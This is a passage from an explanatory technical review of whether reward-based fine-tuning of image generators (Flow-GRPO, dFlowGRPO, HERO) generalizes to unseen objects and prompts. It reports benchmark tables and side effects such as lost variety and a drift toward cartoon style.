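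According to this explanation, training can create a new ability when many prompts fail for the same reason, some of them still succeed occasionally, and these prompts make up enough of the training. Arrangement met all three conditions and had the largest share of the training, with 41% of the prompts the program sampled and 62% of the distinct prompts. The effect of that share can't be separated from the effect of a common fault using the released models, because arrangement is also where the base model had the most room to improve. Zhang and Liu didn't measure the gradients, so they tested the explanation only through its predictions.

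### Objects left out of training

Zhang and Liu trained their own versions on 60 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object and also tested them on the other 20. A short training run on all the skills, using 14,000 pictures, raised the success rate on prompts about unseen objects from 0.46 to 0.53. Making two pictures with the base model instead of one would have raised it as much, and nearly all the gain came on prompts the base model could already solve.

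A longer run used only arrangement prompts and took 108 hours on one 24 GB graphics processor. The table gives the success rate on arrangement prompts as training progressed. The last two columns cover only prompts that the base model had never solved in 32 attempts:

| Pictures used in training | Both objects practised | Both objects unseen | Never solved, both objects practised | Never solved, at least one object unseen |
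|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

After 26,000 pictures, results had improved equally for objects in the training prompts and for unseen objects, but success on prompts that the base model never solved had barely increased. An early rise in the reward therefore doesn't show that the generator is learning a new skill. Successes on the unsolved prompts came later, mainly for objects in the training prompts. One unseen object lowered a prompt's success rate about as much as two did. After 78,000 pictures, the overall rate was 0.38 when only one of the two objects was unseen.

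The gap is unlikely to come from chance differences between the prompts in each group. When the researchers randomly shuffled the unsolved prompts between the groups, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 produced a gap as large as the one at 78,000 pictures. This test doesn't account for random variation between training runs, because they trained each version only once.

Training on the exact prompt made no measurable difference. Of the 59 test prompts whose two objects both appeared in training, 50 were in the training set and nine weren't. After 78,000 pictures, the success rate was 0.53 for both groups. In this experiment the objects mattered more than the wording, so a developer who wants good arrangements of violins should include violins in the training prompts but doesn't need every sentence a user might write about them. A benchmark that tests new sentences about the same objects will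 probably overstate how well a generator handles new objects.

Success rates for both practised and unseen objects hardly changed between 78,000 and 95,000 pictures, and Zhang and Liu don't know why. It's therefore unclear whether unseen objects would catch up in a much longer run.

Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *dFlowGRPO*, report larger gains on unseen objects, using a different kind of generator. Their base model, FUDOKI, builds each picture from 576 tokens, which are entries from a fixed visual vocabulary, and revises them over several steps. The researchers adapted the group-relative update to such models. They too split the GenEval objects into 60 for training and 20 for testing, and then trained for 3,000 steps with a KL penalty:

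| Skill, unseen objects only | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.738 | 0.763 |
| Two objects | 0.458 | 0.776 |
| Counting | 0.663 | 0.820 |
| Colours | 0.723 | 0.793 |
| Arrangement | 0.325 | 0.715 |
| Attribute binding | 0.559 | 0.761 |
| Overall | 0.560 | 0.772 |

Every skill improved, and arrangement more than doubled. This is good evidence that the effect of a hand-written reward isn't confined to the objects used in training. The table doesn't show whether any of the improvement is a new ability, since testing that would require many pictures from the base model for each prompt. It also has no results from the same run for the objects used in training. When Wan and colleagues trained on all 80 kinds of object, the score on the official prompts rose from 0.61 to 0.93. That gain of 0.32 is larger than the 0.21 here, but the test prompts and the length of training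 were different.

All these figures depend on the detector that also supplied the reward. If training taught the generator to draw objects in a way the detector recognizes easily, the score would rise on unseen objects too. No one checked the pictures by eye. Zhang and Liu's conclusions are also based on one base model and one training method, with 39 to 59 prompts in each group of their arrangement run.

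### Longer and differently worded prompts

GenEval's prompts are short and follow a few templates, while people often write longer ones. Wan and colleagues trained the FUDOKI model on GenEval with a KL penalty, then tested it on two other collections of prompts. One of them, T2I-CompBench++, covers colour, shape, texture, number and several kinds of relation. All seven of its scores rose. The score for spatial relations rose most, from 0.10 to 0.28, while the score for non-spatial relations rose only from 0.285 to 0.292.

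On DPG-Bench, which has longer and more complex prompts, the overall score barely changed, from 77.95 before training to 77.86 after. Wan and colleagues suggest that DPG-Bench differs too much from the training prompts, while several parts of T2I-CompBench++ resemble them. So the gain carried over to new objects and similar sentences, but not to detailed descriptions. A developer whose users write paragraph-long prompts should probably train on prompts of that length.

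### One person's taste on related prompts

HERO learns from a few hundred labels that one person provides for a single prompt. Hiranaka and colleagues wanted to know whether its effects would carry over to other prompts.

Two evaluators had each trained a generator on the prompt "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window". One preferred green scenery and the other snow. Each generator then produced the scenery its evaluator preferred for a new prompt, "hiker watching beautiful mountains from the top of a hill". The evidence consists of sample pictures for this one closely related prompt.

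A second test covered content safety. An evaluator trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the single prompt "sexy", marking pictures to reduce nudity. The researchers then tried the model on 14 other prompts that might lead to unsafe pictures, such as "seductive allure" and "artistic body". The share of safe pictures rose from 57.5% to 87.0%, so the unsafe share fell by more than two thirds.

This is a large effect for so few labels, but the change in the weights may not account for all of it. In both tests, Hiranaka and colleagues also reused starting noise they had saved from good pictures during training. They show mathematically that the starting noise keeps some influence on the finished picture, so noise that led to a clothed figure for one prompt may make a clothed figure more likely for another. To measure the effect of the new weights alone, someone would have to run the trained generator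 on the 14 prompts from ordinary random noise.

The 14 prompts are also close to the training prompt, and one of them, "sexy pose", contains it. The base model already made safe pictures more than half the time, so steering made it do so more often rather than giving it a new ability. A company relying on this method would also need to check that the safer pictures still match their prompts and that the results for harmless requests, such as a family at the beach, haven't changed.

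### Side effects on new prompts

Unwanted changes can also carry over to new prompts, as when the Flow-GRPO model lost variety on prompts it had never trained on. Zhang and Liu used an image network to measure how much eight pictures for the same prompt differed. Over 200 new prompts, the average difference fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Some loss is expected, because training removes failed pictures, which fail in many different ways. But when the researchers compared only correct pictures, the difference still fell from 0.34 to 0.24. For arrangement prompts, the trained model tends to place the two objects apart on a plain background, with nearly the same composition each time.

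The model trained with the KL penalty lost very few abilities. Its success rate fell by more than ten points on only one of the 553 prompts, "a person and a snowboard". A version trained without the penalty had almost the same average score, but its success rate fell by that much on ten prompts, and all its pictures had the same pale background. For "a cow and a horse", the base model got 9 of 32 pictures right, the model with the penalty got 30, and the model without it got 3. The benchmark average doesn't show these losses because gains on other prompts offset them.

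Wan and colleagues found a similar benefit from the KL penalty on the unrelated DrawBench prompts. They trained FUDOKI with the GenEval reward, with and without the penalty, and both versions scored 0.93 on GenEval. On DrawBench, the version trained with the penalty did considerably better on most of the other scores.

Rewarding a model for content can also change its style. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for matching the prompt, nearly all of them became more like cartoons. In *Towards Better Alignment*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the score coming only after the last denoising step. If cartoons of a bear washing dishes tend to score higher than photographs, the update reinforces the early steps that set the style as well as those that put the bear at the sink.

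Hu and colleagues' remedy is to change which pictures the update compares. The program denoises a picture part of the way and then finishes it several times from the same point. These versions share a broad style, so a difference in their scores must come from something else. The program trains on the best and the worst of them, and only on the steps after the split. It begins with the last few denoising steps and gradually includes earlier ones. Hu and colleagues report that this improved both variety and the match with the prompt, and worked with several training algorithms. The protection is probably weaker once training reaches the earliest steps, because versions that split there can still end up in different styles.

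A developer can also apply only part of the change. Flow-GRPO stores its changes in a small set of add-on weights, which Zhang and Liu scaled down without further training. At half strength, the model got 59% of arrangement pictures right, compared with 94% at full strength, but its pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 pictures is right) was already 0.96. Someone who plans to make 16 pictures and keep the best one may therefore need only half of the change. A useful next test would be whether half strength also preserves more of the variety.

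### Does the source of the reward matter?

All three kinds of reward have had some effect on prompts outside their training lists, but the results don't show which kind generalizes best. The experiments on the aesthetics predictor and HERO used early versions of Stable Diffusion, while the detailed work on GenEval's rule used newer generators. The tasks also differed. Drawing an unfamiliar animal in an artistic style is much easier than placing two unfamiliar objects correctly, and HERO's 14 prompts are all variations on one theme. The tests of the aesthetics predictor and the GenEval rule also scored images with the same reward used in training.

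How far steering carries beyond the training prompts may depend more on what the reward measures than on whether it is hand-written, off-the-shelf or custom-trained. An artistic style or the absence of nudity means much the same thing for every prompt, so a generator can achieve it with one general change. The correct arrangement of objects depends on the prompt's wording, and improvements in arrangement carried over more slowly to new objects.

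Wan and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, because they also steered FUDOKI with PickScore. On prompts kept out of training, its PickScore rose from 20.87 to 23.00. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that people would choose the new picture 89% of the time, although part of it may come from exploiting the reward. On DPG-Bench, the improvement was far smaller:

| FUDOKI version | DPG-Bench overall |
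|---|---|
| Base model | 77.95 |
| Trained with PickScore | 78.77 |
| Trained with the GenEval reward | 77.86 |

The PickScore version leads by less than one point. It scored lower than the base model in all five of the benchmark's categories, so its higher overall score presumably comes from a different way of averaging. The two trained versions also differed in more than their reward. The PickScore version trained on its own set of prompts for 6,300 steps without a KL penalty, while the other had a shorter run on GenEval's templates with a KL penalty. Any of these differences could have produced even a clear gap between them.

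In the Janus-Pro experiments by Hong and colleagues, every version of the generator trained on the same prompts, so differences in the results are easier to attribute to the reward. On WISE's general-knowledge prompts, HPS improved the smaller generator's prompt matching about as much as the detector did, but made the larger generator's slightly worse. A reward that carries over well on one generator may not do so on another, so developers need to test the finished model on prompts like those its users write.
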